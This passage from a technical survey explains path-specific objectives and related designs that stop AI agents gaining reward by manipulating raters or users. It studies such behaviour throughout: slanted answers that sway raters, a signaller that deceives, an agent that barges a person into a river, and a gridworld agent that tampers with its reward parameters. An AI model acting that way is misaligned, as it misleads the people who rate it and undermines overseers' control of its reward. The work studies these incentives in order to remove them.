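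### Limits on influence instead of a ban

Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis but proposed other remedies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference change as one of several reasons for alignment research to stop treating human preferences as its foundation. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond directly to Carroll and colleagues, arguing that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in realistic settings, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

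Kanwal and Tran would let a system influence people within limits. It should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, and the person should endorse the outcome on looking back. It should not make factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences worse, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. They also limit how far and how fast preferences may move. If $\theta_t$ is the person's preference state at time t, π the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, the difference at each step is

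$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where d measures the distance between two preference states. Each $\Delta_\theta(t)$ must stay below one limit, and their sum over the whole interaction below another.

These limits don't remove the ICI, since the system can still gain by changing people within the limits. Carroll and colleagues' objection to the final reward also applies to the requirement of later endorsement, because a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. A tight enough cap on influence might prevent the conversion, but it could also rule out a good education. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as normative choices, and say that even the baseline should depend on the setting. In some settings it might be minimal intervention, while for an educational system they suggest a comparison with a human tutor.

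## Writing an objective that ignores effects through the human

After designers choose which part of the human state to protect, they need an objective that excludes any reward an answer gets by changing that part. Farquhar and colleagues call their version a path-specific objective (PSO) because it counts only an action's effects along permitted causal paths. Some raters would still be swayed, but an assistant trained on this objective would score no higher by swaying more of them.

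### Switching off a causal path

The PSO builds on a definition in the paper where Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect. He imagines that the maker of the headache-causing drug wants to remove this side effect, and asks whether the drug would still work. To find out, the maker needs to know how well patients would recover on the drug if each of them took only the aspirin they would have taken without it. This removes the path from the drug through headaches to aspirin. Keeping every patient off aspirin would also remove the aspirin they take for headaches with other causes, so it wouldn't answer the question.

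The same distinction applies to raters. Setting H to 0 for everyone would give the plain answer a rating of 6 and the slanted one a 5, but those are the ratings people would give if no answer could sway them. The plain answer sways one rater in ten. Removing only the slanted answer's extra effect on H leaves that tenth swayed, as they would be by the plain answer.

Pearl's general definition works for any set of permitted arrows, called g. It compares a new value x of the cause with a reference value x*, after changing the function for each variable in the model:

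$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g),\; u\big)$$

The inputs $pa_i(g)$ arrive along permitted arrows and respond to the new value x. The inputs $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ arrive along all other arrows, and the modified function fixes them at the values they would have under x*. The background variables u stay the same. The path-specific effect is the total effect of moving from x* to x in this modified model.

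Under this definition, a variable can pass on its change along one arrow and not along another. Suppose an answer X affects a rater's trust Z, both of these affect the rater's understanding W, and trust and understanding determine the rating Y. To credit only the path X → Z → W → Y, one computes

$$Y = f_Y\big(z^*,\; f_W(f_Z(x, u_Z),\, x^*,\, u_W),\; u_Y\big)$$

The function for understanding uses the trust that the new answer produces, while the function for the rating uses z*, the trust that the reference answer would have produced. The answer therefore gets credit for trust that helps the rater learn, but not for trust that raises the rating directly. Holding trust constant would remove both effects. Because trust still lies on a permitted path, this graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on trust. Designers who want to rule out that incentive have to block every path through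 trust.

### The objective in the running example

Besides the permitted arrows, designers have to choose a default action, which serves as the reference value. An action's PSO is then its path-specific effect on utility, relative to the default. With the plain answer as the default and D → H as the only blocked arrow, the average PSO of an answer d is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,H_{\text{plain}}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{plain}}]$$

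The second term is 6.4 for every answer, so dropping it doesn't change which answer scores best. The first term is a nested counterfactual, the rating that answer d would get if raters were in the state a plain answer would have produced.

| Rater | Share | State after a plain answer | Plain answer | Slanted answer, ordinary rating | Slanted answer, rater as the plain one would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
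| Swayed by either answer | 0.1 | swayed | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Swayed only by the slanted answer | 0.6 | not swayed | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Swayed by neither | 0.3 | not swayed | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | | 6.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Under the PSO, the plain answer scores 6.4 and the slanted one 5.4, so the assistant gives the plain answer. The only scores that change are those from the six in ten raters whom the slanted answer can sway but the plain one cannot.

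The total effect of slanting, +1.4 points, splits into −1.0 outside the human (5.4 − 6.4) and +2.4 through the human (7.8 − 5.4). The PSO includes only the effect outside the human.

These two parts add up to the total because the second one starts from the slanted answer. They wouldn't always do so if both started from the plain answer. In the earlier variant, being swayed adds four points to a slanted answer but only one to a plain one, so the plain answer averages 6.1 and slanting gains 1.7 points in total. The effect outside the human is 5.4 − 6.1 = −0.7, and the effect through the human, measured from the plain answer, is +0.6. These sum to −0.1, which is 1.8 points short of the total. The missing points come from the two effects combined, since swaying raters adds more when the answer is slanted. Pearl proves that the total always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of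 the reverse change, which here is −0.7 + 2.4. The PSO therefore drops the combined gain as well, so an assistant can't earn it by giving a slanted answer to raters whom the slant has swayed.

Live raters would give the PSO-trained assistant 6.4 on average and the ordinary one 7.8. A company that picks models by average rating would reject the PSO-trained assistant. Farquhar and colleagues expect a low ordinary return in such cases, because the method assumes the ordinary reward leaves out something the designers care about.

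### The twin-network picture

A twin network is a diagram that shows what happened alongside what would have happened if something had been different. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, give the example of a sprinkler that runs whenever it isn't raining, on grass that turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. One day the sprinkler is on and the grass is green, and we want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. The twin network has two copies of the sprinkler and the grass, one actual and one hypothetical, but only one node for rain, which feeds both. The actual sprinkler is running, so it isn't raining in either copy. In the hypothetical copy the sprinkler is also off, so the grass isn't green.

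*Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee, 2021) credits the twin network method to a 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl and describes how to build the network. One duplicates every variable except the background variables and connects each duplicate to the same background variable as its original. In the hypothetical copy, one cuts the arrows into the variable to be changed and sets its value. An ordinary probability calculation on the larger graph then gives the answer to the counterfactual question.

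The PSO takes its inputs from both copies. In a tutorial, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, draw it for a content recommender. The actual content affects the user's actual preferences. Separately, some safe content determines hypothetical preferences, and these combine with the actual content to give a hypothetical approval, which is what the recommender maximises. The running example has the same structure:

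- The assistant's chosen answer determines the rater's actual state, H.
- The plain answer determines the hypothetical state, $H_{\text{plain}}$.
- The score depends on the chosen answer and on $H_{\text{plain}}$.
- The rater's type affects both H and $H_{\text{plain}}$.

No arrow leads from H to the score, so nothing the assistant does to the actual rater can raise it.

The two copies have to describe the same person. Suppose the raters who are swayed by either answer add eight points when swayed, while everyone else would add four if swayed. The plain answer then averages 6.8, because every rater it sways adds eight. If the hypothetical state came from a different rater chosen at random, the calculation would usually pair it with someone who adds only four, and the average would be 6.44.

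A twin network also shows how a PSO differs from an impact measure, which penalises an agent for making the world differ from what it would have been under a safe action. Suppose the assistant loses a fixed number of points for each rater whose state differs from $H_{\text{plain}}$. Slanting changes six raters in ten, so the plain answer scores best only if the penalty exceeds about 2.3 points per changed rater. The designers have to choose the size of the penalty, and the graph still admits an ICI on H because the penalty depends on H. Ward and colleagues point out that such an agent may also try to stop people from developing new interests, since these would count as departures from the baseline. In their summary, an impact measure makes an agent actively avoid influencing people, while a PSO means that influencing them is not something it tries to do. An agent trained on a PSO gains nothing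 from either changing people or keeping them as they are.

### Several time steps

An agent that converses with a user or recommends content to them takes a series of actions. Farquhar and colleagues model this as a delicate Markov decision process, which splits the state at each time $t$ into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$. For example, the delicate part might be a user's political beliefs and the robust part their newsletter subscriptions. The agent observes both parts and the latest reward, and chooses an action $A_t$. In the general case, the action and both parts of the state can affect the reward and both parts of the next state.

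An action's score depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, recommending a newsletter might score well only if the agent later shows articles that the newsletter's subscribers like. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that later actions follow a policy π, which is the policy the agent currently expects to follow. This assumption also leaves the diagram with a single decision, as the theorem on ICIs requires. The agent repeats the calculation at each step, starting from the actual state at that step.

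To protect the delicate state from an action at time t, designers block two kinds of arrow from that time onwards:

- $A_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$, which carries an action's direct effect on the next delicate state;
- $S_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$, which carries the robust state's effect on it.

Blocking only the first kind would leave an indirect path, $A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2 \to R_2$, where $R_2$ is the reward at time 2. For example, a recommender could persuade someone to subscribe to a newsletter that later changes their political beliefs, and gain from the changed beliefs. The arrows from one delicate state to the next remain, and so do those from the delicate state to the robust state and the rewards. Beliefs can still develop and affect clicks, but the action's effects on beliefs don't count toward the score.

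For an action a and a default action ā, the main result is that the PSO equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

apart from a constant, the expected utility of the default. This is the utility of taking action a and then following π, with every later delicate state set to the value it would have had if the agent had taken ā and then followed π. In a single step, this gives the formula used above for the rater.

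In the earlier two-turn example, being swayed added one point and lasted into the second turn, and slanting only the first answer earned 12.4, against 12.2 for two plain answers. If a plain first answer is the default and the second answer is assumed to be plain, the PSO still gives 12.2 for a plain first answer. A slanted first answer now earns only 11.2, with 5.1 in the first turn and 6.1 in the second, because only one rater in ten counts as swayed in either turn. The assistant therefore starts with a plain answer. A plain second answer is also a point better than a slanted one, whatever state the user is in.

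The assumed policy also affects the protected state. If that policy gave a slanted second answer, 70 percent of users would count as swayed in the second turn even under the default. The totals would be 11.8 for a plain first answer and 10.8 for a slanted one. The plain answer still scores higher in this example, but if the assumed policy manipulates people later, the default can include that manipulation, so the choice of both policy and default matters.

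If the agent can observe only part of each state, designers have to block the paths through the unobserved delicate variables as well as the observed ones. The agent then can't compute the objective by itself, but its designers can if they know the unobserved part.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same graphical criterion to analyse a different design, which trains each action only on the reward from its own step. This removes the ICI on later states but leaves the ICI on the rater within each step.

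### Why no control incentive remains

The proof starts with the modified graph, where, after the blocking, the only arrows into a later delicate state come from the delicate state before it. These arrows trace back to $Z_t$, which the agent observes before acting and can't change. So no directed path runs from $A_t$ to any later delicate state, and therefore none runs through one to a reward. By the graphical criterion in *Agent Incentives*, the modified graph admits no ICI on any later delicate state.

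The proof then uses Pearl's definition, by which the path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in a modified model. In this model, the blocked arrows cut every route from the action to the delicate state, so any function that uses a delicate variable receives that variable's value under the default. Running the model forwards from action a gives $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}$, and subtracting the utility of the default gives the effect. The subtracted amount is the same for every action, so an agent that maximises the PSO in the original model also maximises ordinary utility in the modified one. Its incentives are therefore those of the modified model, which has no ICI on the delicate state.

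In the running example, the ordinary assistant had an ICI on H because its best score fell from 7.8 to 5.4 when H took the value it would have under the other answer. For the assistant trained on the PSO, the plain answer is optimal and scores 6.4. H is the same under either answer in the modified model, so the same replacement leaves the score at 6.4 and the assistant has no ICI on H.

### The barging experiment

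Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small simulation. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path takes so much time that it earns only a small reward. A short path would earn a large one, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. The agent can take the long path, try the short one, or push the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

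| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. The experiment measures how bad this is with a corrected score that gives barging a reward of −11, so the same behaviour scores −11 + 10 = −1. Training on the corrected score would fix the problem here, because pushing someone into a river is easy to recognise and penalise. But designers are assumed to be unable to write such a penalty for a real delicate state, so the agents trained on the PSO were trained without it.

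Their objective instead scores each plan as if the person stays where they are now. While the person is on the short path, that path is worth nothing even if the agent barges, because the scoring still places the person there, so the agent takes the long path.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | PSO return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
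| PSO, no random actions | takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PSO, 10% chance of a random action at each step | takes the long path, or the short one if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The PSO agent without random actions gets the best possible corrected return, although its ordinary return is a tenth of the standard agent's.

The PSO removes the agent's incentive to harm the person but doesn't give it a reason to avoid harming them. With the listed payoffs, an agent that barged and then took the long path would score 1, the same as if it had taken the long path straight away, because the objective doesn't penalise what happens to the person. A small penalty for delay, for example because the ice cream melts, would break this tie in favour of taking the long path straight away. Without one, an agent that chose at random between equally good plans might barge, then find the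 person in the river and take the short path.

### Why the agent still adapts

The agent with random actions sometimes barges by accident. At the next step it observes that the person is in the river, and the objective now holds the position at "river". The short path is worth 10, so the agent takes it. These few episodes raise its average ordinary return to 1.43 but lower its corrected return to 0.9, because each accident subtracts 11 points.

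After an accidental barge, the agent can limit the loss by adapting and taking the short path, which brings the corrected total to −1. The long path would bring it to −10. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the person is in the river anyway. The agent can adapt because only the arrows that carry its influence into the person's position are blocked. It still observes the position, and the position still affects the reward. Similarly, an assistant that protects a user's political beliefs can still respond when those beliefs change after a conversation with a friend.

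The agent adapts in the same way whether it or somebody else caused the change. An assistant that accidentally made a user more trusting could then benefit from that trust, even though it had no incentive to create it.

### When influence is the only way to score

A PSO can also leave an agent with nothing to learn. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests a PSO in two games where one player, the signaller, can deceive the other. In the first game, the signaller is strong 90 percent of the time and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

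The other player's best strategy is to attack only if the signaller retreats. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to defend every time, which hides its weakness and earns 2.9 points on average. The PSO blocked the arrow from the signaller's choice to the other player's decision, so the signaller was rewarded only with the point for suitable behaviour. It then learned to retreat when weak, an honest policy that earns 2.8 points, only 0.1 less than defending every time.

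In the second game, the signaller knows a number that the other player has to guess, and it scores only through that guess. It usually scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would score more from a particular wrong guess. Blocking the path through the other player's decision made every policy score the same, so the signaller learned nothing. It stopped deceiving the other player, but it also had no reason to report the number honestly. The same problem arises when designers protect a rater's entire state of mind.

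Sahbane and colleagues compared the PSO with shielding, which starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a better-scoring policy that passes a check for deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and in these experiments it checked every possible situation, which would be difficult outside such small games.

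## Computing the path-specific objective from data

The path-specific objective (PSO) scores an answer as if the rater were in the state that a default answer would have produced. Each rater reads only the answer the assistant gave, so designers never observe that state. They have to choose a value for it, then estimate how a rater in that state would have scored the assistant's answer.

### Three baselines

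Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for filling in the missing state. Each starts from the robust state $s_t$ and the delicate state $z_t$ at time t and supplies a value $\bar z$ for the delicate state n steps later.

| Baseline | Value filled in | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A trusted policy $\bar\pi$ and a good simulation of the whole system |
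| State | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | A rule $\hat p$ for how the state tends to drift |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of the current state, and reason to expect little change |

In the first row, $p_{\bar\pi}$ is the distribution of the delicate state after n steps of following the trusted policy. For any policy π, with $x_k$ standing for the pair $(s_k, z_k)$,

$$p_{\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid x_t) = \sum \prod_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \pi(a_k \mid x_k)\; p(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, a_k)$$

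Each factor is the chance that the policy picks an action times the chance that this action leads to the next state. The sum covers every sequence of actions and states that ends in $z_{t+n}$. If designers use the agent's own policy and the real effects of its actions in these factors, they recover the ordinary objective and its incentive to change people.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three options and the other two to be heuristics. The policy baseline gives misleading results if the simulation is poor or the trusted policy is untrustworthy. With a drift rule, designers don't have to simulate the agent, but the rule gives misleading results if they derived it from people whom similar systems had already influenced. A fixed state requires the least knowledge but works worst over long periods, in which people would change anyway. For example,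 a recommender that used a fixed state to choose books for a child over several years would plan as if the child's tastes never developed.

Farquhar and colleagues compared all three in their simulated recommender, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The fixed baseline held preferences at their starting values. The policy baseline used the preferences users would have developed if they had seen articles chosen at random. The drift rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead, and none added more than 15 percent to the training time. The comparison took little computation because the simulator stores every user's preferences as a table of click probabilities,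 which no company has for its real users.

### When the baseline decides the outcome

In the running example, the choice of baseline doesn't affect which answer scores higher. A swayed rater gives either answer four more points, so the plain answer stays one point ahead whatever the share of swayed raters in the baseline.

That changes if being swayed affects the score of only one answer. Suppose a plain answer always earns 6 and a slanted one still earns 5 + 4H. If a share p of raters is swayed in the baseline, the slanted answer scores 5 + 4p, which is higher than the plain answer's 6 whenever p is above 25 percent.

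| Baseline | Share treated as swayed | Plain | Slanted | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state, with nobody swayed before reading | 0% | 6 | 5.0 | plain |
| Policy that always answers plainly | 10% | 6 | 5.4 | plain |
| Drift rule taken from users of slanted products | 30% | 6 | 6.2 | slanted |
| Policy that tosses a coin | 40% | 6 | 6.6 | slanted |
| Policy that always slants | 70% | 6 | 7.8 | slanted |

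With a slanted default, the assistant slants every answer and sways 70 percent of its readers, just as it would under the ordinary objective. It still has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on them, because nothing it does can alter the state that the designers filled in. A baseline can therefore remove the incentive without changing the behaviour. A default can also look neutral when it isn't. Half of the coin-tossing policy's choices are manipulative here, even though random choices are a natural baseline for a recommender.

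### Keeping the baseline out of the agent's reach

Farquhar and colleagues require that $\bar z$ not depend on anything the agent's action affects, even indirectly. Otherwise there is again a path from the action, through the person, to the score.

This computation is easy to get wrong with a fixed state. Consider a conversation with two answers, the second of which is plain. Under the original ratings, being swayed adds four points to a user's rating of a plain or slanted answer. Nobody is swayed at the start, and anyone who becomes swayed stays that way. If the designers hold the starting state fixed for both ratings, a plain first answer earns 6 + 6 = 12 and a slanted one earns 5 + 6 = 11. Suppose they instead survey users again after the first answer, use the new reading to compute the second rating, and credit the total to the first answer. A plain first answer then earns 6 + 6.4 = 12.4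 and a slanted one earns 5 + 8.8 = 13.8. The assistant gains by slanting because it changes what the survey records. It may use the new reading to choose its second answer, but that reading must not affect the credit given to the first.

The baseline also shouldn't depend on the policy in training, because the usual guarantees that training will converge would no longer apply. In the version where plain answers always earn 6, suppose the default is the assistant's own latest policy, and the baseline state is drawn from a separate run so that the current answer can't affect it. If the assistant slants a share q of its answers, the baseline treats 0.1 + 0.6q of raters as swayed, and slanting scores better once q passes 25 percent. An assistant that starts above 25 percent learns to slant more, which raises the baseline and increases the advantage of slanting, while one that starts below it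 learns to answer plainly under the same objective.

### What a single step requires

For a single answer, designers can estimate the score from an experiment that gives raters plain and slanted answers at random and records both their state and their rating. The estimate for an answer d is

$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}[U \mid D = d, H = h]\; P(H = h \mid D = \text{plain})$$

In the running example, readers swayed by the slanted answer rate it 9, and the others rate it 5. Plain answers sway 10 percent of their readers, so the estimate weights these ratings by 0.1 and 0.9. This gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4, which is the correct value.

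The formula combines ratings from people who read one answer with states from people who read the other. It is valid only if the rating a person would give the slanted answer in a given state is independent of the state the plain answer would have left them in. Statisticians call this condition cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to worlds that can't both happen. A structural causal influence model satisfies it because the model's background variables are independent of one another.

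The assumption fails if some raters are both easier to sway and more generous once swayed. In an earlier variant, when swayed, raters who can be swayed by either answer add eight points and all others add four. The formula gives the slanted answer about 5.46, but the true value is 5.8. Designers who can measure the trait behind both differences can repeat the calculation for each kind of rater, but they can't check that they have found every such trait. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, note that critics object to cross-world independence mainly because no experiment can verify it.

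Robins and Richardson (2010) describe the experiment needed in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. Researchers would give a person the first treatment, observe the intermediate state, return the person to their original condition, and then give the second treatment while imposing the observed intermediate state. A rater would therefore have to forget the plain answer before reading the slanted one.

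### Several steps and the recanting witness

Over several steps, even cross-world independence between different variables isn't enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. Given a set of blocked arrows, they can't determine the effect of X on Y if some variable W between them meets three conditions:

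- an open directed path leads from X to W;
- an open directed path leads from W to Y;
- a blocked directed path also leads from W to Y.

Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because it has to behave as if X had its new value along one path and its old value along the other. Conversely, if no variables have hidden common causes, experiments can determine the effect whenever there is no recanting witness.

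They illustrate this with AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This question cannot be answered from data because pneumonia is a recanting witness, since it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

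In the PSO for several time steps, the robust state is a recanting witness. In the earlier newsletter example, the subscription affects later clicks both directly and through the subscriber's beliefs, and the objective counts only the direct effect. Farquhar and colleagues identify the robust state as the obstacle, although their restatement of the general condition contains a stray "no" that reverses its meaning. The review *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the condition the same meaning as the 2005 paper does.

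To prove the result, Avin and colleagues constructed two models that agree on every possible experiment but differ in the path-specific effect. These models can be adapted to the newsletter example. A new recommendation gets two-thirds of readers to subscribe, and the default gets one-third. The newsletter changes the beliefs of everyone who subscribes. Subscribers click on six articles a week, but would click on two if their beliefs hadn't changed. Other readers click on none. Ordinary clicks therefore average four per reader under the new recommendation and two under the default. The PSO uses the subscription choice each reader would make under the new recommendation and the beliefs they would have under the default.

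| Reader | Clicks counted by the PSO | Share in population A | Share in population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribes either way | 6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Subscribes only after the new recommendation | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Subscribes only after the default | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Never subscribes | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average score of the new recommendation | | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The default scores 2 in both populations, so the agent should keep it in population A and switch to the new recommendation in population B. The designers cannot determine by experiment which population they have, because that depends on what the same reader would do after each recommendation.

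### Assumptions that restore an estimate

Robins and Richardson describe two further assumptions, either of which would determine the score. The first is that a person's response to one treatment is independent of their response to the other. A third of the new recommendation's subscribers would then also have subscribed under the default, and the new recommendation scores 2.22. The second is rank preservation, which means that the treatment never changes how people rank on the intermediate variable. For a yes-or-no choice, the nearest equivalent is that everyone who would subscribe under the default would also subscribe under the new recommendation. This is true of population B and gives a score of 2.67. Since the observed data fit both assumptions equally well, Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to get an answer. Avin and colleagues add that experiments can determine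 the effect in linear models even with a recanting witness, but human reactions to persuasion are unlikely to be linear.

A simulator avoids the problem because, unlike a real experiment, it can rerun the same reader with the same random numbers under both recommendations. But a simulator of population A and one of population B would match real experiments equally well, so whoever builds the simulator has already made the untestable assumption, perhaps without noticing.

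Bounding the objective requires fewer assumptions than computing it exactly. In the newsletter example, the share of readers who would subscribe either way must lie between 0 and one-third, so the new recommendation's score lies between 1.33 and 2.67. The default scores 2, which falls inside that range, so the agent can't tell which is better. If changed beliefs raised a subscriber's clicks only to three, the range would be 1.33 to 1.67 and the default would score 1, so the new recommendation would be better in any population that fits the data. Breum and colleagues derive such bounds for direct effects with two intermediate variables in sequence, without assuming cross-world independence. Their bounds always contain the true value but may be wider than necessary.

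Another approach replaces the reader's unobservable response under the default with that of a "recanting twin", drawn at random from the people who received the default. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compare the resulting effects with true path-specific effects. In linear models, the two match exactly if the intermediate variables don't interact. Across 320 simulated settings with non-linear effects that differed in direction between individuals, the two measures differed in sign in 5 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the scenario, and gave a different answer about which path mattered more in 15 to 56 percent.

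A wrong sign would be serious for a PSO, since the sign determines whether an action beats the default. In the newsletter example, the new recommendation appears to gain 1.11 clicks over the default in either population when random draws are used, but it actually loses 0.67 in population A.

Designers could also settle for an objective that experiments can determine. Avin and colleagues show that any such objective is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action itself. For the newsletter, that leaves two options. Ignoring everything that follows from the subscription gives the new recommendation a score of 2, the same as the default, so the agent gets no credit for offering a newsletter that people want. Counting all of it raises the score to 4 but restores the incentive to change beliefs.

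### Splitting the answer into parts

Some researchers avoid cross-world quantities by dividing the treatment into components. Robins and Richardson discuss an example of Pearl's about smoking and heart attacks. If nicotine acts only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette has no effect on blood pressure, then a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would measure the harm that doesn't pass through blood pressure. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) extends this idea to path-specific effects.

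An assistant's answer might be split into its factual content and its tone. Designers could then show real raters all four combinations of slanted or unslanted content with a flattering or plain tone, and score slanted content by the ratings it gets with a plain tone. This would give the PSO only if tone affected ratings solely by swaying people and content never swayed anyone. Neither is likely, since people may simply enjoy a flattering tone, and a selective choice of facts can be persuasive. The method also doesn't remove a recanting witness. Robins and Richardson show that the problematic effect remains undetermined for every two-part split of the treatment they consider.

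### Measuring the rater's state

All these calculations require designers to record the human state, but in most feedback systems they can observe a rater's state only through the rating itself. If a slanted answer averages 7.8, they can't determine from the ratings whether it sways raters or raters simply like it better. The PSO gives the answer 5.4 in the first case, as in the running example, but 7.8 in the second. The assistant therefore can't determine which answer to choose from ratings alone, even for a single step.

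Asking raters about their beliefs helps, but the measurement has to be accurate. Suppose a survey correctly classifies 80 percent of swayed raters and 80 percent of unswayed raters, and its errors are unrelated to the ratings. Some swayed readers of the slanted answer then appear in the data as unswayed, and their generous ratings make it look as if unswayed people like the slant. The one-step formula gives the slanted answer about 7.0 instead of 5.4. This is higher than the plain answer's 6.4, so the assistant slants. At 90 percent accuracy, the slanted answer's estimate is 6.36, only just below the plain answer's. Designers can correct for these errors if they know the error rates, but to estimate those rates they need a better measure of the same beliefs for at least some raters.

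The more effective the manipulation, the less data there is for computing the PSO. The heavily slanted answer described earlier earns 4 + 4H and sways everyone who reads it. Computing the PSO requires the rating that unswayed readers would give this answer, but it has no unswayed readers. Statistical methods assume this doesn't happen. The assumption, called positivity, requires every relevant combination of answer and state to have some chance of occurring.

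Recent work on mediated effects can partly correct for variables that designers can't measure. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, use pairs of proxy variables to correct for unmeasured common causes. They apply the method to the effect of prenatal care on premature birth through pre-eclampsia, where exposure to violence or discrimination may affect all three but isn't in the records. For raters, the hidden cause might be a tendency to rate generously, and their ratings of unrelated answers could be one of the proxies. The proxies must carry enough information about the hidden cause, and the method still assumes cross-world independence once that cause is taken into account. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) considers the case where the recanting witness is itself unobserved.

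Researchers on recommender systems have tried to model the users instead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that uses data on users' behaviour to learn how their preferences change, and to predict the shifts that a new recommender would cause before anyone deploys it. The method penalises shifts away from reference points similar to the baselines above, such as a user's initial preferences. In simulations, the penalised systems kept users' preferences significantly closer to these reference points.

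Designers must supply a model of how preferences produce choices. They could predict behaviour directly instead, but then they would have no estimate of the preferences they want to protect. Nobody can observe true preferences, so designers can only check whether the model predicts what users do, and models that disagree about preferences can predict this equally well. The paper's simulated users followed a pattern borrowed from econometrics, with no guarantee that the results carry over to real people. The model also has to learn from people's reactions to content similar to what it will evaluate, so to predict how people respond to strongly slanted content, designers may first have to show it to some of them.

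## Other training designs that cut the path through the human

To compute a path-specific objective (PSO), designers must estimate what state people would have been in after a different answer. Other designs remove the same kind of incentive by changing what the reward depends on, which feedback the agent learns from, or how far into the future rewards count during training. Researchers developed several of these designs to stop an agent from interfering with its own reward function, which may be a computer program, so each one must be rechecked for cases where the agent could influence a person's judgment.

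### A separate model of the user's original preferences

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues redesign the recommender that gains clicks by changing users' opinions. They reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on those opinions. The diagram still admits an ICI on predicted clicks, as the designers intend.

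The model has to predict what the original user would click, but recorded clicks come from users already influenced by earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. This removes the influence of earlier posts but not that of the post itself.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) examines where the model in the same redesign came from. If developers fitted the model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would also change its predictions. Like the frozen reward model described earlier, it can therefore carry over the effects of past influence. It also goes out of date as users' tastes change.

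### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Developers who keep updating the reward model face a further problem, because the agent may be able to affect the updates. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a simulated world made of square tiles. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function they start with pays for rocks instead. The reward at time t is

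$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each parameter Θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by standing on a particular tile. Visiting the user's tile sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters represent the reward model, and the visit represents the human feedback that corrects it.

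A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, while the intended reward function would give 0. The diagram has two paths from the agent's action to its reward. The intended path, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, goes through the state of the world, and the other, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, goes through the reward function. Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with four others.

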